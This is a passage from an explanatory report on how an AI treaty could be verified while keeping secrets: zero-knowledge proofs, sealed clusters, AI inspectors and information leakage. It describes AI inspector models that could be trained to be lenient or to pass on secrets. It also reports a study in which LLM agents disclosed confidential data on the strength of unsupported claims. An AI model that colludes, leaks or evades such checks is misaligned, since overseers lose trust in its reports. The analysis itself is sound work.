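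A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed cluster unnecessary. The developer would compute the proof on its own machines, and the verifier could check it anywhere without seeing the code or the weights. Cankaya recommends adopting this approach if the computation needed for such proofs falls far enough.

Zero-knowledge proofs still take a lot of computation. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the Italian company noze, collects published figures for proofs about running a model, which is simpler than training one. One paper it cites reports 0.008 seconds to run a small network and 0.6 seconds to prove that it ran correctly, 75 times as long. noze also quotes a ratio of about 1,000 from the same paper. Another system, NanoZK, takes 6.3 seconds to make a proof about one component, or about 43 seconds with preparation, and about 22 milliseconds to check it.

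Random sampling reduces the cost here too:

cost of proofs ÷ cost of the run = share of segments checked × cost of proving ÷ cost of computing.

If proving a segment takes 1,000 times as much computing as the segment itself, proving 300 of 10,000 segments takes 30 times as much computing as the whole training run. Proving 300 of a million shorter segments takes only 0.3 times as much as the run, but the developer then needs a hundred times as many saved copies. If the ratio is 75 instead of 1,000, proving 300 of the original 10,000 segments takes a little over twice as much computing as the run. Both ratios come from small networks, and training involves steps that running a model does not, so the true figure could be quite different.

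A proof can also be sound without hiding anything. *Sable* (2026) proves that a language model's answer came from the weights its provider committed to. For the three models it covers, the proofs are 106 to 477 mebibytes long, and one processor core checks them in 19 to 56 seconds. But the checker sees the prompts, the answers and some of the values inside the model, so a company that used this version with a closed model would in effect publish the model. The researchers plan to add zero-knowledge layers.

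*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training. Its stated guarantee is that a developer can't swap in other weights, change the declared design or claim a score on a public set of texts that the committed weights don't reach. A treaty body could use such a proof to confirm that a test result belongs to the right model. To check a cap on compute, it would need a proof about the steps that produced the weights, not just the result.

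### AI systems as inspectors

Fingerprints and proofs work for questions that a short program can settle. They don't help much with questions that require some understanding of a laboratory's code, such as whether it contains a forbidden kind of research.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives such questions to a language model running inside a protected part of a computer. The model reads the private files and answers the verifier's questions with true or false. The computer signs the answers, and the files stay where they are. Because the number of questions is limited, the verifier can extract provably at most about 80 bits of information per session. A page of text is about 20,000 bits, so extracting one would take about 250 sessions.

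This comes close to the ideal of an inspector who forgets. The two governments would have to agree on a model, and each might fear that the other had trained it to be lenient or to pass on secrets. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the inspection also depends on how capable the model is. The host supplies everything the model reads, so the host has an opportunity to mislead it.

Language models also have trouble judging whether they are in a secure environment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested ten models that had to decide how much confidential information to disclose in a protected environment that would be deleted afterwards. The models disclosed more when given only an unsupported written claim that the environment was confidential. When they received technical proof that it was secure, some disclosed much more, some didn't change and a few disclosed less.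 When the proof failed, all ten disclosed less than they did with no protected environment. The models could recognise a warning sign but couldn't reliably confirm that they were safe. A treaty should therefore not let an AI system decide what it may reveal. A fixed program that releases only agreed answers would be safer.

Some questions also depend on facts outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company whose AI has identified a molecule as a useful drug. A possible partner could repeat the laboratory test, but would need a sample of the molecule and could work out its secret structure from that. The paper also cites earlier results showing limits on how quickly anyone can verify a computation that queries an outside source, even when nothing has to be kept private.

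### What still leaks

A pass-or-fail verdict gives the verifier one bit of information, but the verifier also sees how many commitments arrive and when. If all segments are the same size, the verifier can work out the size of the run by counting them. If the developer commits to new code before each experiment, the verifier can also count the experiments, and a sudden pause may mean that one failed.

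A data centre can hide much of this by sending a fixed number of fingerprints every hour, whatever its chips are doing. Cankaya's taps work somewhat like this, because they compute fingerprints of blocks of traffic regardless of where one file ends and the next begins. The developer's equipment can also release fingerprints in batches or at random times. But the verifier may want labels linking fingerprints to jobs, to help it choose useful checks. Better labels make the checks more effective but also reveal more about the laboratory's schedule.

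Faults can also leak a little information. If the verifier's computer deliberately gives a wrong answer, the two verdicts disagree and neither leaves the room, but the verifier learns one bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya suggests an agreed limit on faults. With one unexplained fault a month, a malicious computer could leak about 12 bits a year, plus whatever it could convey through the timing of the faults.

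The harm from these leaks depends on what they reveal as well as on their size. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) shows that limiting how much information escapes need not limit the harm by the same amount, because an adversary can use the few bits it gets to answer its most valuable question. Eighty true-or-false answers are too few to transmit a training pipeline, but a rival could use them to learn which of 80 promising ideas a laboratory has adopted, then concentrate its own research on those. This weakness is more serious for algorithmic insights, which are often short, than for weights.

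The rule that the machine checks can also reveal secret information. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret system obeys a public rule without revealing anything else about the system. But if the rule is so specific that only one system could satisfy it, anyone who reads the rule can reconstruct the system. The researchers leave how to write rules that avoid this to future work.

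Daley, who cites the work on leakage in six narrow verification tasks, also points out that a mathematical guarantee such as a zero-knowledge proof restricts only what the exchanged messages reveal, under stated assumptions. It has no effect on what an intelligence service learns from satellites or informers.

### Counting compute or judging methods

The sealed cluster can check a rule about compute without any person or program having to understand or judge the developer's methods. It reruns the segments using the developer's code, counts the operations and compares the total with the cap. The counting program contains no secrets, so both governments can read all of its code. It could also report that the run was below the cap without giving the total.

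Rules about the content of training might forbid certain methods or types of data, or require developers to use only approved models. Cankaya argues that knowing total training compute is not enough to enforce such rules, and therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt would need limits on algorithms and data as well as compute.

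A program that looks for forbidden methods must contain a description of them. Anyone who can read the program can therefore learn which techniques the treaty's experts consider powerful enough to ban, which would help someone trying to cheat. If the program is kept secret to prevent this, the AI developer being inspected can't confirm that it does only what the treaty allows.

The verifier may have its own reasons for secrecy. Harack points out that a test for knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain that knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions can train its model to pass. In his neutral data centre, each side could keep its material from the other. The developer would still need some assurance about what a hidden test measured, since without seeing the questions, it might not be able to tell whether they were about weapons or training methods.

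A list of permitted methods, as in MIRI's draft treaty, exposes less. The cluster reports a pass if everything in the code is on the list, and it can do so without revealing which approved methods the developer chose or how it combined them. But if it reports a fail, the verifier learns that the developer has something new. Before using the new method, the developer has to explain it to the people who decide whether to approve it, and new methods are the ones a rival would most want to see.

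An AI inspector might decide whether a training method is dangerous without revealing the method to anyone. Both governments would then have to accept the AI's judgment without being able to examine the method themselves, and current evidence gives them little reason to do so.

### How close this is to use

The published estimates depend on what a treaty would require.

| What a treaty might use | Estimate of readiness |
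|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| FlexHEG processors | One version designed and tested in under two years, according to a 2024 estimate |
| Checks on what data centres compute | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort |
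| Detection of AI emergencies, and response to them | Not possible today, and perhaps possible after five years |

The first row comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which also reports that the strictest proposed level of auditing is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level would combine surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips. The second row comes from Baker and colleagues, the third from Scher and Thiergart, and the last two from Harack and colleagues.

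The two-year estimate for FlexHEG dates from November 2024, and apparently no such device is in use yet. Such estimates usually assume that someone funds the work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers have solved a long list of problems. They call for pilot projects and for teams that try to break the designs.

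Some practical work has begun. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a demonstration in which the parties inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack, who described it in April 2026, thinks companies and safety institutes could use the approach widely now. The partners wanted the test to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how the technology would work between hostile governments. *Network Traffic Hashing*, written in the style of a laboratory notebook by engineers at the design company Amodo, reports how fast different kinds of hardware can compute fingerprints of network traffic, which is one component of a tap-based system.

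A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests starting with a less ambitious system that produces enough evidence to raise an alarm without proving what every chip was doing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the United States could use location checks and remote inspections to enforce its own export controls now, and learn which of them would be reliable enough for a treaty.

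None of these methods finds chips that a state never registered. The sealed cluster can examine only the work that someone brings to it, and a tap monitors only the traffic on its own cable. A state with a large secret stock of chips could therefore pass every check, so the whole scheme depends on records from chip factories and intelligence about hidden sites.

Until the devices exist, governments could give inspectors more access instead. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about AI treaties partly because on-site inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. Letting inspectors count chips reveals little about the host's methods, but checking the content of a training run this way would again require a person to see the code.
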